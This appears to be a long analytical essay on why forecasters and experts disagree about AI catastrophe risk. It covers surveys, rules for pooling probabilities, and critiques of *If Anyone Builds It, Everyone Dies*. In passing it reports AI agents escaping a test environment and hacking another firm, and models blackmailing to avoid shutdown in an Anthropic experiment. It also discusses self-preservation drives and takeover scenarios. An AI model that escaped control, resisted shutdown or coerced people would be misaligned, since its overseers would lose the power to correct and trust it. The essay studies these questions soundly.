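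Most of these questions are due to be settled at the end of 2030, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 already bears on two of them. One is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it has sought power, which includes hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents did hack into another firm, but they did so during a test of their hacking ability, and stopping a group of agents may not count as disabling the underlying system. If the answer turns out to be yes, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 30% and the median sceptic would put it at 0.2%.

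The break-in is also relevant to METR's question, since the agents got out of their test environment. But a break-in doesn't show that a model can copy itself or resist being switched off, and in this case people and their AI tools detected the agents. The question's wording could also cause a dispute, because participants who imagined different ways of avoiding shutdown were in effect forecasting different events. A model might rent servers from several companies, so that other copies survive when one is switched off. Hiding inside a well-defended data centre would be much harder.

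AI systems have also become much better at programming since 2023, but this was never likely to bring the two sides together. Both groups had already estimated about a two-in-three chance that an AI would be able to reliably write 10,000 lines of faultless code by 2030. The median sceptic said that whether this happened would make no difference to the risk.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, in a survey suggested by one of the participants. The survey covered deliberate or accidental extinction caused by AI, the human population falling by more than half, and average human well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 10.

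| When at least one of these first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

The medians in a column needn't add up to 100%, because each may come from a different person. Based on the last row, the chance of at least one severe harm within a thousand years is 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as substantial evidence for the third explanation, that the sides disagree about the longer run, especially about how soon AI will become dangerous.

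The sceptics expected AI to match people at most mental work this century, but their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. In interviews and written comments, sceptics gave reasons for the long delay. Even an AI that could do nearly all mental work might leave many important tasks to people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and a machine with no body would struggle to control physical resources. Societies might also decide not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

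The disagreement about dates is hard to interpret because "replacing humans as the main force" could describe very different worlds, including one where people lose a war against machines and one where they follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well. Some participants said they would not necessarily consider the change bad.

Agreement about the next thousand years may also mean less than it seems to. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over such a period, and people may choose moderate figures because they have no idea what will happen. The timing also affects what to do now, since someone who expects the danger after 2200 can leave most of the work to later generations, who will know more about it, while someone who expects it before 2100 can't.

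Asking about a less severe harm without extending the period didn't bring the groups nearly as close. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics' doubts about killing the last few survivors therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The groups were especially far apart on whether an AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. The sceptics thought only a small share of the goals an AI might have would give it a reason to do so, and that an AI indifferent to people would be unlikely to make the effort.

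Some sceptics still found their own figures alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high".

### Different ideas of what is extraordinary

The fourth explanation was that the two sides disagree about more than AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For sceptics, it was that humanity would die out within a few decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. For concerned participants, it was that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent, given that many large mammals died out after people arrived.

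The two sides also disagreed about whose view depended on a long chain of events. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people list everything that must go right for it to survive. Carlsmith's premises are an example of the first method and the survival stories are an example of the second. The two methods can produce very different estimates of the risk.

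Participants who shared an outlook could still disagree about what a particular event would mean. The organisers asked about a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic gave it 2%. Across both groups, ten people said that such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Among the concerned participants alone, five said more likely and six said less likely. Some people saw the growth as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

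Rosenberg and colleagues offer less support for this explanation than for the others. They noticed the pattern in what participants wrote and said, but didn't measure anyone's outlook separately from their views on AI. They suggest checking whether the same people disagree about theoretical arguments in unrelated debates, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast more accurately. If the concerned participants trusted long theoretical arguments only when the subject was AI, a general difference in outlook would be a poor explanation.

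### Whether participants gave their real reasons

With 11 people on each side, one unusual participant could change the results. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the original participants, with some people counted more than once and others left out. A few of the concerned group's top cruxes stayed near the top, but most of the sceptics' cruxes changed rank so often that their order was largely due to chance.

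The organisers had also picked people who disagreed strongly and were willing to cooperate, so the results may not apply to people with moderate views or to the angriest participants in public debate.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading and sessions with specialists in AI risk, but the concerned group had no equivalent programme on why forecasters distrust dramatic predictions. The project therefore tested sceptics' response to the case for high risk better than it tested concerned participants' response to the case against it.

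Some answers were also unstable. Participants considered a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. With ten minutes to think, the concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% for existential catastrophe in that scenario, well above their usual figure. With an hour, they gave 17%, which was below it. One of them said 90% and another said 6%. Perhaps some thought mainly about what the disasters would reveal about AI, and others about how governments would respond.

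People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet growing political attention was the most common reason they gave for lowering those estimates. One sceptic, after arguing privately about how many zeros to put after the decimal point, removed one "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher.

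Rosenberg and colleagues accept that views on AI may depend partly on outlooks that people can't easily put into words, or on motives unrelated to evidence. They noticed that sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether the groups differed in personality. If these factors explain the disagreement, participants' reported cruxes may be mostly explanations they constructed afterwards. Asking the same 22 people again in 2030 would be a good test, because their estimates for each answer are already on record. If METR announced that models had the three abilities and the sceptics stayed at 0.1%, their stated crux would not have been a real one.

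Freeborn and colleagues studied what changes people's minds by observing the forum Change My View, where a badge marks each reply that altered the poster's opinion. They used a language model to sort the replies by the methods of persuasion they contained, then estimated how each method was related to winning a badge.

Conceding a point had the largest positive coefficient, at 0.86, followed by showing empathy, at 0.39. Attacking the other person's assumptions or arguments had a coefficient of −0.37, and changing the subject −0.48. Citing authorities or one's own expertise made no clear difference. The size of each effect could vary from one discussion to another, so these figures don't translate directly into a chance of success. Persuasion was also hard to predict. Freeborn and colleagues asked language models to read part of a discussion and forecast whether a badge would follow. Even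 after adjustment, the forecasts were slightly worse than using the average rate.

The forum's discussions were not about AI risk, and its members had invited others to challenge their views. Participants in the adversarial collaboration summarised their opponents' views and had moderators to keep the conversation friendly, but their estimates hardly moved. Part of the contrast may come from how each study measured change, because a forum member can award a badge for a small revision. A concerned participant whose estimate fell from 25% to 20% could honestly have awarded a badge, even though the new estimate was still more than 150 times the median sceptic's.

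## What weight the opinions of experts and forecasters deserve

An outsider who learns that one group of careful people puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.12% may want to skip their arguments and ask what experts in general believe, but the answer depends on which experts she asks and how she words the question.

### Recent estimates

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about one in ten replied. The results appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the mean answer was 18.3%.

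The median had been 5% in 2023. It was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, though those rounds asked about an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with extinction as an example. The doubling since 2023 may overstate the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024, when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question.

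The people who didn't reply to the invitation may also think differently from those who did. If only a quarter of them would have given at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%, and the median answer would be well below 10%. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. The answers also date from long before the break-in at Hugging Face.

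The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

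| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no date | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

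The two 10% figures refer to different events. A machine takeover that killed nobody would count only in the first row, while an AI-designed virus that killed a billion people would count in the second but probably not the first. The panel's figures also can't be combined into an overall estimate without a probability for each speed of progress. Expectations about speed seem to be only part of the dispute, since the median expert's estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, whereas the final estimates of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 150.

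Superforecasters aren't always less worried than experts about AI. Respondents to the panel survey also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction.

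### How the question changes the answer

In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, answers reportedly depended heavily on how the question was asked. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

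The format and the examples changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% because it looks small, and it may not occur to her to write 0.00001%. The lightning example prompts her to consider whether extinction is even less likely. If that example changes her answer from 1% to 0.00001%, she probably had no settled estimate.

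Changing a question's wording seems to affect answers much less than changing the scale. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2023 survey worded its extinction question four ways; three gave a median of 5% and the fourth gave 10%. One of the researchers behind the institute's expert panel has described the 750,000-fold effect as a problem with measuring very low probabilities, not as a sign that any rewording will move people so far. If so, the choice of format would affect the sceptics' 0.12% more than the concerned group's 20%. Researchers could check by randomly assigning experts to one format or the other.

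An answer can also mean something different from what readers assume. In an earlier round, the institute asked its panel what percentage of members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had best matched the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the description after critics objected. A panel member could answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", or because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would.

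Survey results also depend on whether the question mentions extinction. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. This doesn't contradict the 10% median, because a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about fake news or unemployment.

### Who counts as an expert

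AI Impacts counted people as experts if they had published at AI venues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required at least two years in a relevant role, such as work at an AI laboratory or a governance organisation, or at least three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. The second definition includes many people who chose their jobs because they were worried about AI's dangers.

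Experts in a University of Queensland (2026) study gave each of 18 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce it. Five would stay above 10% even with practical precautions. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave no more than a one-in-four chance, by 2031, even to an event with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Overlap between the 18 risks could explain much of this gap, and so could the Queensland study's definition of "catastrophic", which included a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. But a reader who saw only one of the studies would get a very different idea of what experts expect depending on which one it was.

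Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers, most of these from the fellowship that funded his work.

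Respondents tended to hold one of two outlooks. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool agreed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 for the claim that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. The groups were closer on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, with safety researchers averaging 3.7 and academics 3.4.

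Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of the safety debate. "Instrumental convergence" is the term for the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gain resources, and this claim is a central step in the main argument for high risk. 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but his table contradicts this.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

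Respondents who were familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises, but his evidence for this is weak. People who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, so the concern may have come first. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. And since 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, some evidently accepted much of the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

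Field also tested whether reading would change respondents' views. He randomly assigned them one of four short texts, three that warned about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the texts had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, and a short excerpt conveys far less than the wider literature. Still, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks on such material and hardly changed their views either.

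An average over "AI experts" therefore mixes people who know different things. A machine-learning engineer can judge well whether current methods can produce very capable systems, which is the first of Carlsmith's six premises. But the engineer has no special knowledge of how governments and companies would respond to accidents, which partly determines whether his fifth premise holds, that power-seeking would grow until nearly everyone had lost power. Safety researchers know the arguments about goals best, but those in Field's sample were slightly less familiar with the harder concepts of ordinary machine learning. Superforecasters have a proven record, though mostly on questions settled within two years. No group has a record of predicting whether new technologies end civilizations. It makes more sense to ask each group about the steps it understands than to give everyone's final figure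 equal weight.

### When equals disagree

When two people seem equally well informed, and so equally likely to be right about a question, philosophers call them epistemic peers. David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly and each work out the share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither should be more confident in her own answer than in her friend's.

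Adam Elga argued in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that you should judge how likely you are to be right in a disagreement before you hear the other person's answer. If you think you would have a 50% chance of being right if the two of you disagreed, you should still think so once you discover that you do. Otherwise you could become convinced that you are the better judge just by comparing answers with her many times and deciding each time that she had made the mistake.

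Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 2%. Carol reads it correctly and says 2%, while Dan misreads it and says 40%. If both move to the midpoint, they end at 21%, and the evidence has no further influence. Kelly thinks Carol is entitled to stay closer to her figure than Dan is to his, because she reasoned well. According to Freeborn and colleagues, Kelly also worries that someone who has already weighed the evidence behind a peer's opinion may count it twice if she treats the opinion as additional evidence.

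But Dan also believes he is the one who reasoned well. Kelly describes what the evidence supports, but that is little help to someone who can't tell whether she is in Carol's position or Dan's. Moving towards the other person's view protects her against mistakes she can't find. When the two can redo the calculation together, as with a restaurant bill, they should do that instead. Much of the reasoning about advanced AI is hard to check this way, which strengthens the case for moving towards the other person's view.

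Elga's view requires people to meet in the middle only if they regard each other as peers. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many connected questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights belong in a correct theory of ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these, so she has no reason to consider Beth equally likely to be right about abortion. Beth can say the same of Ann. They can't set all the connected questions aside and judge each other on the rest, because too little of the rest bears on abortion.

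People who disagree about AI risk could use the same excuse. They typically also disagree about whether machines will have lasting goals, whether progress will be sudden, whether long theoretical arguments deserve trust and whether the fate of other species is relevant. Each of Field's two outlooks is a cluster of positions on questions like these. A sceptic who thinks the other side is wrong on every point has no reason to treat its 20% estimate as the opinion of an equal.

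But the excuse is only partial here, because the two sides share much more ground than Ann and Beth. They can compare their records on questions whose answers are now known, and in the tournament experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides agreed on the chance that AI would outperform people in most fields this century, and each could summarise the other's case. These are reasons for mutual respect that don't depend on who is right about catastrophe. The excuse also doesn't show that either side is reliable, since both can use it and they can't both be right, and Ann's low opinion of Beth rests on views that Beth disputes.

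### Combining 20% and 0.12%

An outsider who wants one figure from the two groups has to choose a rule. The simplest is the average:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

The other common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. The concerned group's odds are 1 to 4 and the sceptics' are about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 × 832 is about 58, so the pooled odds are 1 to 58, or about 1.7%.

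Averaging is right for someone who thinks one of the groups has the correct figure and that each is equally likely to be the one. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups read the same evidence imperfectly, and that each was as likely to overstate the odds by a given factor as to understate them by it. Someone who accepts the resulting 1.7% has to believe that the concerned group's odds are about 14 times too high and the sceptics' about 14 times too low.

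Much of the disagreement seems to come from a few large assumptions, such as whether machines will have lasting goals. If so, one side is probably much closer to the truth than the other. That favours averaging their views, though not necessarily with equal weights.

Extreme answers also affect the rules differently. If the sceptics said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to about 0.5%. This sensitivity to very small estimates is a drawback when people are unsure how many zeros they mean. If the concerned group said 40% instead of 20%, the average would double to 20%, while the geometric mean would rise only to 2.8%.

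A drawback of averaging probabilities is that the result depends on whether the outsider averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups accept that some new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of high risk. They move to 50% and about 0.5%, which average to 25%. If the outsider had averaged first and then updated her 10%, she would have reached 31%. The results differ because the evidence also favours the group that thought it more likely to appear, so she should no longer weight the two groups equally. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 6.5% in either order.

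With this average, giving opponents even a little credit can change a participant's estimate a lot. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% but allows a 10% chance that the concerned group's 20% is right should move to about 2.1%, more than 17 times her starting point. A concerned person who gives the sceptics' figure the same chance falls only from 20% to 18%. To stay below 1%, the sceptic must give the concerned group's figure less than about a 4.5% chance of being right. That requires a lot of confidence that the other group is wrong, even though it forecasts near-term events about as well as her own.

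A sceptic can object that under this rule anyone can raise her estimate by naming a large enough number. If she gives 1% of the weight to a stranger who says 99%, her estimate rises by about one percentage point. This is a fair objection to giving weight to everyone with an opinion, but a weaker one to giving weight to people whose record she can inspect. She could also use the geometric rule if she is prepared to defend its assumption about errors, and the same 10% weight would then raise her estimate only to 0.2%.

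### How many separate opinions there are

Both rules give 20% when two people both say 20%. Whether that is right depends on how they reached that figure. Suppose each started from a prior of 5% and then found separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which raised their estimate to 20%. Combining their evidence would mean multiplying the ratios, which gives 54%. If all their evidence came from the same book, the second opinion would add nothing and the combined estimate should stay at 20%.

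Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their median answer was 10%. He points out that the models probably repeat what was in their training data, including published polls of experts, and reflect choices their developers made. Their answers are therefore an extreme case of overlapping opinion, closer to a few views repeated many times than to 241 independent ones.

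Human experts are less alike, but many of them have read the same few books and essays and talk to one another. In the Nordic poll that Omni reports, the three mathematics professors who gave the highest estimates all work at Chalmers in Gothenburg. They may have reached their views separately, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were strangers.

A formula gives a sense of the loss. If n people's errors all have the same spread, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is about as accurate as the average of

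n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,489 answers that AI Impacts combined would be worth about ten independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation, but at 0.1 even a million respondents would not be worth more than ten. A large sample tells us accurately what researchers think. It says much less about whether they are right.

Experts in a field can also agree because of who chose to enter it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 50 are very worried about AI. If 20% of the worried students and 0.5% of the others become safety researchers, the field gains ten worried members and about five unworried ones. About two thirds of the new researchers were therefore very worried before they started. Selection works in the opposite direction at AI companies, since people who think the work is intolerably dangerous are less likely to apply. Surveys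 could separate selection from learning by recording people's views when they enter a field and again some years later.

The most striking estimates often come from unrepresentative groups. Klainerman cites Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that mostly those with something to say agreed, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews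 show that there is serious alarm inside the companies, but they don't show how common it is.

Interests can distort estimates on both sides. Employees with shares in an AI company gain if the public thinks its products are safe, though they may also gain if the public thinks them extremely powerful. Safety researchers depend on funders who consider the danger serious. Academics who criticise either camp can win attention for it. One of Palisade's interviewees, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. But viewers can't tell from her employment alone whether her estimate is too high or too low, or by how much.

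A statement is weak evidence if the speaker would have made it even if it were false. A company spokesman who would call his product safe in any case provides almost no evidence by doing so, and neither does a campaigner who would call it deadly in any case. An employee who gives up a well-paid job to warn about her employer provides more, because she would be less likely to leave if she had doubts about the warning. Leaving is good evidence that she is sincere, but whether she is right depends on what she knows, and colleagues who know the same things may have stayed.

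## What a case for high risk has to establish

If employees who know the same things can draw opposite conclusions, an outsider eventually has to examine the case itself. Someone who wants to show that the risk of catastrophe is high has to do six things.

1. State the outcome, the date and the conditions. Otherwise evidence for a mild disaster can pass as evidence for extinction.
2. Defend a starting probability. Evidence alone doesn't yield a figure, because readers with different priors end up in different places.
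3. Include all the relevant evidence, especially whatever counts against the claim. An advocate who may leave things out can find five alarming items whether the risk is high or low.
4. Say which arguments share an assumption, so that readers don't count it several times.
5. Judge each piece of evidence against the best rival explanation. Almost anything looks like strong support when the only alternative on offer is a poor one.
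6. Change the background assumptions and see whether the result holds. If it doesn't, admit it, because readers with other assumptions will otherwise think the result applies to them.

A case for high risk has to define the outcome carefully, because the same fact can be evidence for one kind of catastrophe and against another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction and the collapse of civilization from a third outcome, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilization's direction. If AI systems ran most companies and ministries and looked after everyone well, that would reassure someone who fears extinction but alarm someone who fears a loss of control. Carlsmith's six premises are more exact than most, but even he warned that he was giving subjective probabilities to imprecisely defined claims.

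An experiment by Anthropic shows why rival explanations matter. In an invented scenario, several leading models resorted to blackmail to prevent their own shutdown. Suppose blackmail has an 80% chance of appearing if models have acquired dangerous aims and a 10% chance if they are reliable assistants. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises a reader's probability of dangerous aims from 5% to about 30%. But the models may have had no dangerous aims and misread what they were supposed to do in the artificial scenario, in which case blackmail might have a 60% chance. If this explanation accounts for three quarters of the probability that the models have no dangerous aims, the chance of blackmail without dangerous aims is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 47.5%. The ratio drops to about 1.7, and the reader's probability rises only to about 8%.

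### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares are unusually clear about what outcome they predict and under what conditions. Their thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads, points out that the book also claims that humanity may well build such a system with methods like today's, and that it should take drastic action to stop until it has better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the title claim as an easy call, but they don't say the same about how soon anyone will build a superintelligence.

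A reader who wants to know her own chance of dying this way therefore also needs to know how likely superintelligence is to be built. *On AI Doom* (2026) gives a 15% chance that current methods will, within ten years, produce AI as good as an average professional at virtually all valuable mental work. It gives another 25% chance that AI will reach that level in the same period after one or two breakthroughs, and it treats superintelligence as a further step. Someone who accepted these figures and was certain of the book's thesis would still put the risk within ten years below 40%. It could be below 15% if a system built after a breakthrough would not count as "remotely like" today's.

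The argument for the thesis has four main steps.

| Step | Main support | How a critic can resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves a system with drives its builders didn't intend | Theory, an analogy with evolution, and some evidence from current models | Engineers can test and correct a system, which evolution couldn't |
| A far more capable system will satisfy those drives in ways that leave no room for people | Theory | The drives may be limited in scope, as most people's are |
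| Methods that controlled weaker systems will fail, and nobody will get a second try | Theory and an analogy with space probes | Lessons from weaker systems may carry over |
| The system will defeat humanity | Analogies with chess and with unequal wars | Intelligence may not be enough without armies, factories and years of experiments |

The theory behind the first step is that training rewards behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same behaviour. In an example from the book's website, engineers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might end up with a liking for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, since any of these would have led it to paint the barn. The analogy is with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes, but did so by giving them desires such as the one for sex. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception, which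 let them satisfy that desire without passing on their genes. Harms notes that the barn example doesn't mention evolution, so a critic who rejects the analogy still has to answer the example.

The second step is that, for most drives, a machine's best plan wouldn't keep people alive, because they use resources it could put to other uses and they might switch it off. This follows only if the drives are open-ended, since a machine that wanted one red barn, and was content once it had it, would have little reason to take over the world.

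For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that space probes sometimes fail because engineers can't tinker with them after launch. But many probes work, so the analogy shows that the problem is hard, not that people will fail. The last step rests on comparisons such as the Aztecs facing guns, or a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The winners had better technology, but they also had the industry and soldiers to use it. Harms answers that an ambitious AI could acquire money, allies and access to laboratories, which is plausible but conjectural.

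The book therefore offers direct evidence for part of the first step and relies on theory or analogy for the rest. It could still be right, but near-certainty is hard to justify on this evidence. For the four steps to have a combined probability of 95%, each would need a probability of about 98.7% given the ones before it.

### How the book fares with its reviewers

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but argues that Yudkowsky's case for putting the probability above 98% does not survive scrutiny. It also expresses concern that MIRI's overconfidence has made the issue less credible. Other reviewers focus more on whether the book will persuade readers. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* welcomes a simple and clear statement of an argument that Yudkowsky had spread over more than a million words of blog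 posts. Transformer's *Book Review* concludes that the book will not jolt the world into action. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, by contrast, insists that only the truth of the claim matters.

Harms defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, but he thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as they are has made a mistake. He writes that no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone extremely confident. He attributes Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism to many years of looking for solutions and finding none. Yudkowsky declines to give a probability of catastrophe, partly because his estimates have been so unstable, but Harms guesses that he would say about 99%, assuming someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment.

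This is a reasonable defence of the authors, but it implies that the book doesn't contain the whole case. Readers can't inspect their years of failed attempts, and the failures are ambiguous. If alignment is practically impossible with current methods, the chance that a small group would fail is close to 100%. If it is merely very hard, the chance might be 60%, so the failures would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 in favour of practical impossibility.

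A case for high risk also depends on its starting probability. To reach 95%, given that somebody builds a superintelligence, someone who starts at 50% needs arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of 19, while someone who starts at 10% needs 171. Sceptics often defend a low starting probability by pointing out that people have predicted the end of the world many times. *On AI Doom* reviews the record and finds only one earlier fear that lasted and that experts shared, the fear of nuclear war. Physicists did worry that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated that it wouldn't and mostly stopped worrying. Experts never took the danger from the Large Hadron Collider very seriously, and those who study the climate don't expect warming to cause extinction. If this is right, the record of serious warnings is too short to support either a very low starting probability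 or a high one. Laplace's rule gives 1/3 after a single warning that hasn't come true, but that figure comes almost entirely from the rule rather than the record.

The near-certainty also depends on the assumption that a superintelligence would have lasting, open-ended aims. Suppose a reader is 70% sure of this and would put the risk at 20% if it were false. Even if she were certain of the rest of the argument, her overall estimate couldn't exceed 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 20%, or 76%. Harms replies that companies keep making their systems more agent-like. That supports the assumption, but a system can carry out longer tasks without having aims that outlast those tasks.

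### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6%

The most detailed exchange about the book is between Harms and a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones fail.

| What might save us | Chance | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
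| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near-disaster leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog considers a 2.6% risk horrifying and wants far more work on alignment. He also gives about an 8% chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity in other ways, such as through misuse. His total is therefore roughly one in ten, and quoting only the 2.6% makes him sound much calmer than he is.

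Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he made each figure conditional on the failure of the earlier defences, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms is more convincing on the details. Several of the reasons for expecting better methods to work, such as rewarding good behaviour and training in varied situations, are part of the ordinary training that has supposedly already failed. If removing these duplicates halved the second 70%, the total would rise from 2.6% to 5.6%.

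Harms also thinks that two of the five defences don't count against the book. If humanity never builds a superintelligence, or shuts it down after a fright, it has done roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. He would prefer only two stages, that we might not build it and that it might be fine if we do. Removing the two defences that involve stopping leaves a risk of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, which is nearly three times the original figure but still far from certainty. Most of the dispute must therefore concern alignment. Replacing each 70% chance that alignment succeeds with 30% would raise the risk to 39%, and replacing each with 10% would raise it to 65%. Even if alignment were certain to fail, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate would be 80%, because it includes a 20% chance that machines couldn't win.

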